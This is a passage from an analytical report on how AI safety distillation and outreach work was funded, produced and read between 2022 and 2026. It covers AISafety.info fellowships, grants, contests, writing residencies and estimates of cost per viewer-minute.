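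The submission form would close on 22 June, the team hoped to decide by 29 June, and fellows would start on 3 July. A student on summer holiday could start at such short notice, but few people with a job could resign in time.

Another write-a-thon ran from 25 to 28 August, while the second cohort was still working. *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon (Aug 25-28)* (Siao, 2023) offered the same prizes, totalling $2,200, and counted valuable edits as well as good articles. Siao recommended the event to people who didn't know where to start in AI safety or how much they could commit, and called it "legitimate peripheral participation", a term for newcomers doing small but real tasks in a community. Some questions were basic enough for writers without much technical knowledge.

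Siao promised another event for September, but the team scheduled it for 6 to 9 October, just after the second cohort finished. AISafety.info (2023) advertised it as a distillation hackathon where participants could practise writing, win prizes and be considered for future fellowships.

The organisers do not seem to have published how many people took part in any of the three events, how many articles they wrote or who won, so nobody can compare the cost per entry with that of the Berkeley contest. The write-a-thons also let a fellowship organiser spend $2,200 to see a whole group of applicants at work for three days. That would have been good value if it prevented one bad appointment at $7,500.

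### From question to published answer

Some questions came from readers. In the fellows' first monthly check-in, AISafety.info invited people to type any question, basic or advanced, into the search box and request an answer. Others came from the team's list, which recorded whether somebody had started, sketched or half-written an answer. Participants in the June write-a-thon could also make up a question, after asking on Discord whether it suited the site.

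Each answer had its own Google document. A writer claimed it to avoid duplicate work, then drafted a few paragraphs with links to outside resources. The team's template, visible in AISafety.info's working copy of one answer, had spaces for other phrasings of the question, related questions and rough notes. The related questions the writer listed would open on the site when a reader expanded the answer.

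Writers in the write-a-thon could use a language model to write the first draft, but they had to disclose this in a comment and take responsibility for anything the model made up. Under the guide, they were not supposed to do this unless they knew the subject well enough to notice made-up claims.

The writer then started a Discord thread and tagged a group called "feedback", whose members had volunteered to comment. After much comment and revision, a writer who was highly confident in the answer could tag a "reviewer", who decided whether it was ready for the site. These last steps were optional during the write-a-thon, and most articles were not expected to get that far. After publication, any reader could still comment or suggest a change by clicking the answer's edit button, which opened its document.

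This was more checking than any contest or grant had provided for a distillation. But most of the people who commented on drafts were other writers on the server, not newcomers to the subject. The procedure also did not require an expert to read the answer, and the team said in its Manifund application that it still intended to increase its contact with experts.

The AISafety.info team invited wider criticism of the site on 5 October 2023 in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. It most wanted to find factual and logical errors, especially subtle ones, and asked specialists willing to advise on their own fields to get in touch. A reader who was not an expert in AI began with the section for newcomers and got stuck on its first sentence, which said that AI systems were growing "increasingly capable". The reader wanted to know what kind of systems these were and what they could do, and expected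 the next lines, on superhuman skill and human extinction, to lose anyone without a background in AI. The team agreed that the section probably needed more text and links, but said it was hard to serve every audience because an answer that justifies each claim becomes too long to be an overview.

One outsider found a problem in the opening paragraph that participants in two fellowships had not caught. This supports the suggestion in Wentworth's thread that distillers should watch someone from the intended audience read a draft. It also raises a doubt about the single link, because a computer science student and someone who has never thought about AI need different first paragraphs, and the site could open with only one.

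Another reader found the interface confusing, because closing one of several open questions left the rest on the screen and it became hard to tell which question had led to which. The team already planned to change this.

### Counting the answers

The site had 280 published answers and hundreds of drafts at its soft launch. The Manifund application gives about 300. The increase can't be calculated because the announcement of the first cohort mentioned only seed content, not the number of answers before the fellowships.

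The two funders had paid about $100,000, or roughly $357 for each of the 280 answers. Some of those answers already existed, so each additional one must have cost more, perhaps much more. But the fellows also spent part of their time improving old answers, and some of the drafts they left behind may have become answers later. At 520 hours per fellowship, the money would have paid for about 6,900 hours of work, or 25 hours per published answer. That seems a lot for a few paragraphs, but much less so if it includes reading the sources, commenting on other people's drafts and rewriting older text.

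The number of answers is also a poor measure of their quality. The application acknowledged that the quality might never justify a full launch. It also warned that the site might convince people that AI is very powerful without convincing them that it is hard to make AI do what its users want. Such readers might decide to build it faster. An answer could have this effect even if every sentence in it were true, so a reviewer checking facts would not notice the problem.

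### What happened afterwards

At the soft launch, the team promised news of a third fellowship soon, and money for one seemed to be available. Lightspeed Grants, which later funded Carroll, had offered $75,000, enough for two full cohorts. It had not accepted the team's larger request to fund developers. The team had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

Announcements of a third cohort or of the programme's closure are hard to find. If no third cohort ran, the people who attended the August and October events hoping for a place were working towards a job that never opened. In February 2026, AISafety.info still said on its donation page, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, that donations would allow it to continue running distillation fellowships. This is weak evidence that the programme was active, because the wording closely follows the 2023 application, including its hope of hiring a chief executive.

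The clearest sign of a change is an undated appeal, AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, which opens with "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with what it called a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000 to cover three to four months, evidently at the old rate of spending. The appeal had raised $375 by February 2026 and $395 by May.

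The fellowship does not appear in it. The team had committed its remaining resources to finishing a better chatbot and a video with Miles. If more money came in, it hoped to make more videos, translate articles and hold outreach events, with writing more articles last on the list. Five fellows would have cost $12,500 a month, slightly more than the project's entire normal budget, so even in better times it could not have paid for a full cohort and anything else. The fellowship most likely lapsed when the money from its original funders ran out and the team turned to other formats. Schwall, the first of those funders, seems to have kept some interest in the project. A Richard Schwall appears among the donors on its page, with a note praising Miles's videos and adding that Stampy "looks promising, also".

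AISafety.info survived at least into 2026. Its homepage credits a global team of specialists and volunteers. An introductory series that it later posted on the EA Forum mentions more than 300 other articles, up from 280 at the soft launch, so the collection appears to have grown slowly once the cohorts stopped. Alignment Research Feed, a site that collects new work on AI safety, lists an AISafety.info article dated 26 February 2026 on representation theorems, which set out when a person's choices between gambles can be described as maximising expected utility.

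## Who read and used the work of 2022 and 2023

Few of the people who received this money counted their readers, but the AISafety.info team did. In July 2023, the month its second fellowship began, a LessWrong user asked how many people visited the site each month and how many of them ended up wanting to get involved. A team member replied that the site's various addresses drew about 20,000 unique visitors a month, and expected many more once Miles judged the answers good enough to promote in his videos. In another reply, the team described the traffic as "pretty low". Neither reply included the number of visitors who wanted to get involved.

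A monthly count of unique visitors counts people again if they return the next month, and may count someone twice if they use two of the site's addresses. It also includes everyone who left after a few seconds. At that rate, the monthly counts would add up to 240,000 visitors in a year. If one in 20 of them read an answer that saved ten minutes of searching (both figures are invented), those 12,000 readers would have saved 2,000 hours. The roughly $100,000 that funders spent on fellowships would then come to $50 per hour saved, the lowest of Gleave's prices for a junior safety researcher's time. But a site for the general public mostly saves time for people who aren't safety researchers, many of whom would not have searched at all.

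### Watching visitors use the chatbot

There is better evidence of what visitors did once they arrived, but only for the site's chatbot, which answers typed questions about AI safety. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* is a set of notes by someone who watched all the screen recordings of the chatbot in use from early June to the beginning of August 2024. Most of the early users were the site's own developers, running tests. Many of the other visitors scrolled a little and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked another, and those who did almost always picked a suggested one. The note-taker concluded that their interest was very casual.

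A few outsiders asked the chatbot their own questions. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI desperate to fulfil its objective wouldn't simply change the objective. A person in Iowa asked whether anyone had considered making the world less zero-sum as a principle for alignment, and had to rephrase the question a few times before the chatbot understood it. A game programmer in Cape Town, thinking of moving into AI safety, asked for advice. The note-taker found all the replies satisfactory. Other people used the chatbot in Spanish and Chinese, apparently without trouble.

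The team had hoped for readers like these, and the LessWrong user had asked about people like the Cape Town visitor. But the recordings stop when the visitor leaves, so they don't show whether the programmer changed jobs.

According to the notes, some visitors also missed what the fellows and volunteers had written. One typed "What is instrumental convergence?", which refers to the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources. The site had a human-written answer, but the chatbot wrote a new one because the visitor typed the question instead of choosing it from the list. Another visitor asked about "warning shots", small disasters that might alert people before a fatal one, and then opened a human-written answer that was only one line long. The note-taker suspected that some of the text was missing. The chatbot also failed to answer someone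 who asked whether AI would kill everyone.

The recordings probably understate how much people read. The note-taker often saw the mouse move as if the visitor were opening menus, but no menus appeared on the screen. The notes also cover only recordings that involve the chatbot, so they leave out anyone who read articles without opening the chatbot.

### Seven pieces of paid work

For the other projects, the signs of use are mostly remarks by people close to the work. The table covers the two best entries in the Berkeley contest, the work of four Long-Term Future Fund grantees, and AISafety.info.

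| Work | Signs that somebody read or used it | What those signs miss |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja, *Understanding Selection Theorems* | Wentworth, whose research it explains, thought its author was about ready for MATS | Whether it helped anyone who did not already understand the research |
| Wu, *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* | The organiser and a couple of others found the contest entries helpful | Which entries they meant, and what they did with them |
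| Carroll, five posts on singular learning theory | Readers discussed the posts, and a planned sixth grew into a research agenda that others published | How many people worked through all 72 minutes of reading |
| Marks and two others, review of alignment agendas | The fund's record gives no title | Any use by a funder or research group that saw it privately |
| Udell, distillation and research | The fund's record gives no title | Any help it gave his colleagues on Team Shard |
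| Lintz, distillation in AI governance | One public post in 2025, which may not have come from the grant | Documents he shared privately |
| AISafety.info | About 20,000 visitors a month in 2023, and the chatbot recordings of 2024 | Whether visitors understood or remembered the answers |

The evidence of readership is best for Carroll's posts. They accompanied a workshop, which gave some people a reason to read them, and at least one reader knew the subject well enough to argue with him. Khoja had one very well-qualified reader, Wentworth, who did not need the explanation.

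The contest published its entries in a way that made them hard to follow. The results post on the EA Forum sent readers to the finalists' entries through links and a page on the club's website. Readers could vote or comment on an entry only if its author also posted it on a forum. The results post had 47 points and no comments. One of the $500 winners, Jasper Day of the University of Edinburgh, had not yet given permission to share his entry when the results came out, so only the judges could read it then.

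### Points and links

The use of forum posts is easier to trace. The page for *Call For Distillers* lists later posts that link to it, with their scores as of September 2025. Counting each title once and excluding the call's own copy on the EA Forum, the list has 23 posts, some of which appeared on both sites. Eighteen date from 2022 and four from 2023. After April 2023, the only new links came from two posts about LessWrong's annual review of old writing. The table gives the most relevant of the 23.

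| Post | Date | Type | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* | June 2022 | Career advice | 69 | 265 |
| *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* | December 2022 | Explanation | 174 | – |
| *Calling for Student Submissions* | April 2022 | Announcement of the Berkeley contest | 48 | 102 |
| *Another call for EA distillers* | August 2022 | Appeal for writers | – | 68 |
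| *Distillation Contest—Results and Recap* | July 2022 | Results of the Berkeley contest | 34 | 47 |
| *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* | August 2022 | Announcement of a course | 23 | 20 |
| *AI Risk Intro 2* | September 2022 | Introduction to the field | 22 | 11 |
| *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* | July 2022 | Explanation, written for MATS | 15 | – |

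People liked plans for producing explanations better than most of the explanations that resulted. On the EA Forum, the Berkeley contest's announcement got more than twice as many points as its results. This is partly because more people might enter a contest than want to understand a specific topic such as adversarial perturbations.

Judging by their titles, only three of the 23 posts are explanations or introductions, and seven concern careers, training or recruitment. The list is a poor sample of distillation, though, because most writers who explain a paper have no reason to link to Wentworth's post, while someone advising students on how to enter the field has a good reason to.

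*Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* was the clear success. It explains a theory by Garrabrant, a winner of the AI Alignment Prize, for reasoning mathematically about time and cause. It appeared nearly seven months after the Berkeley deadline, and its inclusion on the list does not show whether anyone paid for it.

LessWrong's annual review is a stricter test than karma because it asks users to look back at posts at least a year later. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users published 5,330 posts in 2022 and gave 579 of them a preliminary vote. The 363 posts with at least two votes could receive a written review. The 168 that received one, about 3 percent of the year's posts, went to the final vote, including Wentworth's call.

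The written reviews are useful because people describe what a post did for them. One reviewer had been able to repeat the vocabulary of "inner alignment", the problem of a trained system's own goals differing from what its training rewarded, but it "didn't click" until a later post explained it differently. Funders of distillation hope for this effect. But a post gets such a review only if a regular user remembers it and takes the trouble to write one, so the reviews are a poor guide to explanations for newcomers. The 2022 review also could not include Carroll's series, which appeared in 2023, or a PDF on a student club's website.

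### The distillation wave

One of those reviewers wrote under *Call For Distillers* that "Distillation Projects" had since become fashionable. The reviewer thought some of the results were great but many felt "kinda meh", and now flinched on seeing the word "distillation" in a title.

The comment also appears in *All of Raemon's Comments + Replies*. Raemon is Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong team member and moderator who has been an organiser on the site since 2011. According to the notice *Vote in the LessWrong review*, voting started on 15 January, after two weeks of nominations and a month of reviews, so he probably wrote the comment in December 2023 or January 2024. He was well placed to notice a change in what people posted on the site, but his verdict is an impression of many posts, none of which he named.

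Arnold did not claim that Wentworth's post had caused the wave, and thought the community was probably ready for one anyway. He thought the results were disappointing because good distillation takes a lot of skill, while people naturally write distillations when they are trying to understand something. He accepted that this was a reasonable way to learn, and recalled perhaps having advocated it himself. When LessWrong featured the post in 2022, its curators also recommended distillation as a way for newcomers to start contributing. Many newcomers did this, and readers had to sort through the results.

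Suppose readers come across 20 distillations a year, ten of them good. Then 40 learners each post one, and two of those are good. There are now more good explanations than before, but a reader who picks at random opens five posts for every good one instead of two. Explanations are meant to reduce research debt, but in large enough numbers they add to the noise that Olah and Carter counted as part of that debt.

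The label "distillation" may also have lost value. Once many readers share Arnold's dislike of the word, a skilled writer does better to leave it out of the title. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* left it out and the MATS exercise on Hubinger's work did not, but one pair of posts is weak evidence, and the two subjects may have interested different numbers of people. Voting should help readers find good distillations, but only after enough people have read the bad ones.

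Arnold pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers rather than distillations. He thought that contests, and the distillation exercises at MATS, do not automatically produce people who specialise in distillation. Most of the evidence fits this view. Berkeley ran one round of its contest and paid for one text per winner. Two of the three explanatory posts on the list scored 22 points or fewer on LessWrong, including the one written for MATS. Carroll, whose posts have the most evidence of being read and used, was already trained in his subject.

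Somebody who distilled one of Wentworth's posts reported that the work took about three days, of which understanding the mathematics took only two or three hours. Even with eight-hour days, around nine-tenths of the time went on finding a way to explain it. The distiller sent Wentworth several drafts and talked to him several times, which took up perhaps two hours of his time. The distiller was still not satisfied. The original point now seemed fairly obvious, and the explanation seemed far too wordy.

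Two hours was probably time well spent for Wentworth, whose own attempts to write up results decently took much longer. The arrangement was less worthwhile for the distiller, who concluded that Wentworth already writes well by the field's standards and that explaining other researchers' work would be more valuable. Contest entrants had no particular reason to look for the worst-explained paper, and the winner at Berkeley chose to explain Wentworth's work.

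Arnold's explanation is less convincing for the schemes that did set out to train people. In *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum*, the organisers hoped to help people "continuously grow and become great distillers" through six weeks of practice. AISafety.info paid its fellows for three months and gave them editors. Either should have suited Arnold better than a contest. But the practicum's organisers admitted they were unsure what makes a distillation great, and AISafety.info's introduction still confused an outsider after two rounds of fellowships. Training may take longer than three months, or it may need teachers who did not yet exist.

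### What became of the people

Even if many of the texts were mediocre because beginners wrote them, the schemes might still have been worthwhile for how they helped the beginners. Richardson ranked recruitment above useful explanations when announcing the contest, and some of the people paid went further into the field.

Callum McDougall, a Cambridge student, won one of the $500 prizes. Twenty-three days after the results appeared, Hallgren's practicum, which taught people to explain research, announced him as its co-lead. Carroll moved from distillation into research, and then to the Gradient Institute, following the path that Wentworth had expected many distillers to take.

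We cannot tell from these careers what the money caused. Hallgren and others had been working on the practicum since about April, so McDougall may have joined them before he won anything. Carroll had already chosen his subject, and later received money from Lightspeed as well. His narrower claim, that the fund enabled him to write the posts, is believable.

The schemes also picked people who were already likely to do well. Contest judges rewarded students who could explain a technical paper, and AISafety.info hired applicants who had spent weeks writing for it unpaid. Such people would do better than average even if the prize or stipend had no effect. The better the judges are at spotting talent, the more impressive the winners' careers will look, whether or not winning helped them.

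Other things were also drawing people into alignment. One participant in the LessWrong review, judging from occasional conversations with newcomers, would not have been surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so because of a single post about how bad the outlook was. Another said a post on how to think about language models first got them interested. The Berkeley contest opened in April 2022 and both AISafety.info fellowships had been announced by June 2023, so a student might have read the alarming post, entered the contest and applied for a research programme within a few months, and might later credit any of the three with drawing them in.

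The natural comparison is with people who applied and were turned down. Richardson planned to ask organisers at other universities whether the contest had brought new people to their groups, but somebody would also have to follow the 31 entrants who won nothing. If 6 of the 17 winners and 5 of the 31 others were working in AI safety two years later, the rates would be 35 and 16 percent. With so few people, that 19-point gap could easily be luck, because the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is about 13 percentage points. Even if it were not luck, it might only mean that the judges had chosen well.

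Choosing at random would solve the second problem. AISafety.info came close to this by accident with the random prize at its write-a-thons. A proper version would draw fellows by lot from all the qualified applicants and then keep in touch with everyone in the draw. A funder would need nearly 40 fellows, and as many applicants who were not chosen, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 50 percent in the share who go on to work in the field. AISafety.info's two funders had given it enough money for 13 full fellowships.

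## 2024 to 2026: writing residencies, media grants and language models

Most schemes that began in these years paid people to reach the public, not to explain results to other researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for both for years and continued to until at least March 2024.

### The Long-Term Future Fund after April 2023

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe some of the grants the fund made in the eleven months from May 2023. Robert Miles received $121,575 for a year, including a $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other costs. He planned to make videos, help researchers communicate their work and keep building AISafety.info. His typical video drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, and many researchers apparently liked how he presented their ideas. The managers also thought he was cheap to fund, since he could have earned much more elsewhere.

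Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought Miles's work on the FAQ, the online community and private advice to researchers was probably less valuable than his videos, and Miles had not released a video for about a year. The manager who assessed the application still thought this other work was well worth funding. The advice is the closest of these to distillation, but few people outside those conversations could judge it.

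Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains about 15 websites and other projects, including AISafety.info, received $99,330. The money paid for upkeep, software and 1.25 full-time-equivalent staff, not for a new cohort of writers. One manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. They worried that the group was taking on too many projects, and that newcomers who met the field through its work might be unimpressed. The application passed on a vote. Zhang explained that the fund leaned towards projects that one manager loved and the others felt neutral about, because it thought these were more likely to be big successes than projects everyone mildly liked.

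A third grant came closest to Wentworth's idea of an adjunct distiller. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had worked on activation addition, a way to steer a language model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. The main results were already on LessWrong, and the fund gave them $40,000 to work with outside writers who would turn the posts into an academic paper. Wentworth had wanted writers to make formal work intuitive, but these writers had to do the reverse. The managers hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous, and that other senior researchers could later publish in the same way without spending much of their own time. At Gleave's price of $100 an hour, the arrangement had to save 400 hours to cover its cost.

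They also saw a risk that better steering would make AI products more useful and so speed up the development of more capable systems. The research-debt calculation leaves out this risk. A clear account of a steering method saves time for everyone who reads it, including people whose work the fund would rather not speed up. Zhang still guessed that the grant was the right decision.

### Contests for the public

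On 31 May 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, opened a contest offering $50,000 for creative educational work on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at most mental tasks (*Announcing Superintelligence Imagined*, 2024). Entry was free, and entries could be in almost any medium. Each had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" As in the Center for AI Safety's argument competition, the funder had decided part of the answer in advance, in this case that superintelligence could threaten humanity.

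According to the results of the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* contest (2024), nine judges chose from more than 180 entries. They liked Suzy Shepherd's film *Writing Doom* so much that the institute added a $20,000 grand prize to the five planned $10,000 prizes. The prizes averaged about $390 per entry, roughly twice the Berkeley figure, but only one entrant in 30 won money, compared with more than one in three at Berkeley. Seven runners-up received honourable mentions but no money.

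*Writing Doom* shows how far the work had moved from distillation. It takes place among television writers who must make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a PhD in machine learning answers their objections. A viewer can learn the standard arguments from it, but not who made them or what has happened to them since. The other winners included a set of magazine covers from the future, a graphic novel and a video interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The interview's producer thought Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition, so the prize may have led to the interview itself. But the maker of one runner-up, an 80-minute animation, had produced part of it before the contest began.

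The Future of Life Institute's next contest looked more like an exercise in explaining a text. It offered more than $100,000 in prizes for work about *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the institute's Anthony Aguirre, with a deadline of 30 November 2025. Entries had to show an understanding of the essay's key ideas (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Aguirre and his colleagues were the judges, so a clear account that misread the essay was unlikely to win. Entries also had to inspire people to act, so an entrant who explained the essay accurately but argued against it would presumably have done badly.

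### Money for people with an audience

Since 2025 the Future of Life Institute has also made grants to online creators through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, citing limited public awareness of where AI is heading. It prefers applicants who already have a following and would discuss AI safety regularly, and it requires grantees to disclose the support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the programme had funded 30 projects, and that some creators who had worked with the AI safety movement mostly posted about other things. The institute does not list the grant amounts on the programme's page.

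Its examples of fundable work include a newsletter that explains new AI safety papers, a daily AI news channel and a podcast for general listeners. In September 2026 the institute gave priority to the industry's race to replace human workers, harmful incidents, and the loss of control over advanced AI. A newsletter on new papers could cover all three subjects, but an explanation of a theorem about abstraction, for example, would have little chance of funding.

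In May 2026 the institute also recommended $250,000 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which engages storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. That grant was slightly larger than the Long-Term Future Fund's five grants for distillation between January 2022 and April 2023 combined.

### Paying to write

Inkhaven, a month-long residency in Berkeley, charges its residents. Its organiser argued in *The Inkhaven Residency* that many talented people never develop the skill to write influential essays, except in ways that also serve as social media strategies. Residents therefore had to publish a blog post every day. The first cohort began in November 2025. Astral Codex Ten gave the cost of the second, in April 2026, as about $3,500, with some scholarships. An AISafety.info fellow had received $2,500 a month, so a resident paying full price was about $6,000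 worse off for a month's writing, before counting any lost wages.

Charging residents reduces the amount the organiser needs from donors, but it leaves residents with nearly all the risk, whereas an unsuccessful contest entrant loses only time. It also favours people with savings, who are not necessarily the best explainers.

The schedule did make people publish. According to a humorous account, *Every Lighthaven Writing Residency*, all 41 first-cohort residents finished and wrote 1.7 million words between them. If the figures are right, each wrote nearly 1,400 words a day. The organiser, announcing the second cohort in *Is there no way to put more emphasis on quality*, mentioned one writer who published ten posts in a day. Another resident read about 80 percent of everything the cohort wrote.

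The essays Inkhaven used as models were about startups, ethics and science, so alignment was only one of the subjects a resident might choose. The daily deadline also suits pieces that can be written in a day better than longer work, such as the distillation of one of Wentworth's posts that took about three days. But if writers need dozens of attempts to become good at explaining, a month of required daily publication may train them better than a contest that asks for one polished piece.

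The Frame Fellowship is a residency in San Francisco. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its organisers report that they accepted 11 of more than 150 applicants for the first cohort, which ran from January to March 2026. Fellows received funding, studio space and mentoring from established creators, including Miles. Over eight weeks they produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views, or about three pieces a week each and 27,000 views per piece. The organisers called the cohort a success, but some applicants already had large audiences, so some of the views may not be due to the fellowship. A fairer count would subtract the views each fellow's videos usually drew before January.

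### What a minute of attention costs

Funders of video at least have some estimates of cost-effectiveness. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to price the attention that AI safety channels attract, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health programmes. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for Manifund, did most of the analysis. Austin Chen, who works there, wrote in his preface for Manifund that videos were among the site's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieved.

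They measured the benefit in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Where creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watched a third of the video. The other terms are weights he chose.

- ***Qa*, the audience.** A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. Somebody richer, more influential or at a turning point in a career counts for more. Normal values run from 0.1 to 100.
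- ***Qf*, fidelity.** This covers how well a video conveys its message and how important the message is. The average Miles video counts as 1. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video gets 0.5.
- ***Qm*, alignment of the message.** This runs from 1, for exactly what the funder wants people to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

The total is then divided by the cost, which counts the creator's unpaid time and subtracts any income from advertising and sponsors. Abramovitch estimated that good channels get roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and ordinary YouTube advertising about 8.

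Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had 31.6 million viewer-minutes and, assuming $100,000 a year for ten years, cost $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave the audience a weight of 12, and the other two weights were evidently 1, so the adjusted figure is 31.6 × 12 = 379.

In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the EA Forum copy of the analysis, Miles disputed both the watch time and the funding figures. His channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated that his many appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, added another 97.3 million. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. The table applies each correction in turn and keeps the weight of 12.

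| Version | Minutes watched | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| Real watch time on Miles's channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| The same, counting grants only | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 |
| With Computerphile, leaving out his earliest videos | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 404 | 4,849 |
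| With everything on Computerphile | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The largest figure is 15 times the smallest, although the weight is the same in every row. The lower rows are too generous because they leave out the years when Miles paid for his own work and whatever Computerphile spent. Some of his grant money went to projects other than videos, which has the opposite effect. A funder could defend any figure from about 400 to 2,000 for his own channel.

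The weights are even less reliable. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly after asking about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, or at a regular social event. Their answers show which creators that group remembers, but not who typically watches Miles. Michaël Trazzi, whose own channels had scored badly, said people naturally thought of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber.

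Abramovitch had estimated that Trazzi's TikTok clips produced 18 minutes of watch time per dollar before any weighting. Trazzi supplied the true watch time, 4.15 million minutes, which raised the figure to 160 even at the $26,000 cost that Abramovitch insisted on. Abramovitch then gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1. Trazzi proposed 2, and halved it to 1 after another commenter objected that hardly anyone absorbs much while scrolling. The choice of weight is a matter of judgement, and it changes the result from 16 adjusted minutes per dollar to 160.

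Several readers doubted that minutes were the right unit. One asked whether 4 million people watching for an hour is better than 100 million watching for two minutes. Abramovitch was unsure, but fairly confident that he would choose 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over the 100 million. This implies that he values a minute of a long video at least half as much as a minute of a short one. Another reader ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, which put Trazzi's TikTok clips first with 217, while Miles had 7.

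Lucia, a commenter on the forum, objected that the formula measures viewing, not any change in the world. Another reader compared it to counting the bed nets a charity hands out without counting cases of malaria. Percy, who makes interactive educational videos, thought an honest title would have promised the cost per view, since YouTube does not report whether viewers understood. In his own workshops, he asks people at the start and end how important the AI revolution is. The share who rank it with the evolution of humans rises from about 10 to 40 percent, but people can change their opinion without understanding the subject any better.

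Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video to get viewers to email their political representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, more emails than a much bigger channel generated for the same campaign. A funder who wants emails can use that figure directly, but emails are a poor sign of whether people have followed an argument.

The estimates also describe channels that survived, and one commenter pointed out that a funder deciding whether to back new creators must include those who started and gave up. Abramovitch noted that he had measured average returns, not the return on the next dollar. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* nonetheless cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as a reason to pay 20 emerging communicators for three months. Its fellows would have been beginners, while the average came largely from people who had been making videos for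 years. It is unclear whether the fellowship went ahead.

The formula gives odd results for distillation. Carroll's five posts on singular learning theory cost $8,000 and take 72 minutes to read. To match Miles's score of 379, they would need about 42,000 complete readings by average people, or 421 if every reader counted as 100, the top of the normal range. A specialised explanation can therefore compete only if its few readers are given very high weights, which a funder would have to choose before doing the calculation.

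The formula also counts time spent as a benefit, whereas Olah and Carter count it as a burden. If a writer finds a way to explain a result in 20 minutes instead of 60, the explanation does better by the research-debt measure, but its score under this formula falls by two-thirds. The formula makes sense for a funder competing for the attention of people who would otherwise watch something else, but not for a researcher who has to understand a paper by Friday and wants to do so in as few minutes as possible.

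### Explanations on request

A researcher in that position can now ask a language model. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 for six months to build language model tools that would help alignment researchers get feedback and generate content. He seems to have moved on to research, since Zhang and colleagues discuss his results mainly in connection with sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable parts of a model's internal activity.

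Language models weaken the case for paying a distiller. The explanation in the earlier example took 80 hours to write and saved each reader five hours, so it needed 16 readers to break even. If a model already saves each reader three of those hours for almost nothing, the human explanation saves only two more and needs 40 readers. If the model saves four and a half hours, the explanation needs 160 readers, which is more than many alignment papers are likely to get. A model can also answer follow-up questions, as a teacher can.

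Errors are the main complication when readers ask a model for explanations. If an expert spends two hours checking one published explanation, everyone who reads it benefits. A hundred readers who each ask a model may get a hundred different answers, and the readers who need an explanation are the least able to spot mistakes in it. AISafety.info requires its writers to know enough to notice a model's made-up claims, and most of its readers would not meet that requirement.

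Miles's correction to the cost analysis may be a small example. He got the figure of $300,000 by asking Deep Research, an AI research tool, how much funding he had received, and was surprised that it was so low. Abramovitch had already cited the same figure, from a public list of donations, as the total from the Long-Term Future Fund alone. The fund's reports show four grants to Miles totalling $275,537, so $300,000 is plausible for that one funder. If the tool drew on the same list, it may have missed other income, which only his bank records could confirm, and the lower rows of the table would then be too high.

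Some of the work that Wentworth wanted done is harder to hand over to a language model. A model can explain a paper to someone who has chosen to read it, but the reader still has to know that the paper matters. A good literature review involves deciding which disagreements are still active, and readers need a reason to trust that judgement. An adjunct distiller works with ideas the researcher has not yet written down, so the model has no text to explain until someone has asked the right questions. A funder who still wants to pay for explanation would probably do better to fund this work than clear retellings of single published papers.

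Student contests have a further problem because they used explanations as evidence of talent. In 2022, a student who explained a difficult paper clearly had probably understood it. To be as confident now, organisers would have to talk to finalists about their entries, which would take more time from judges who already had too little at Berkeley.
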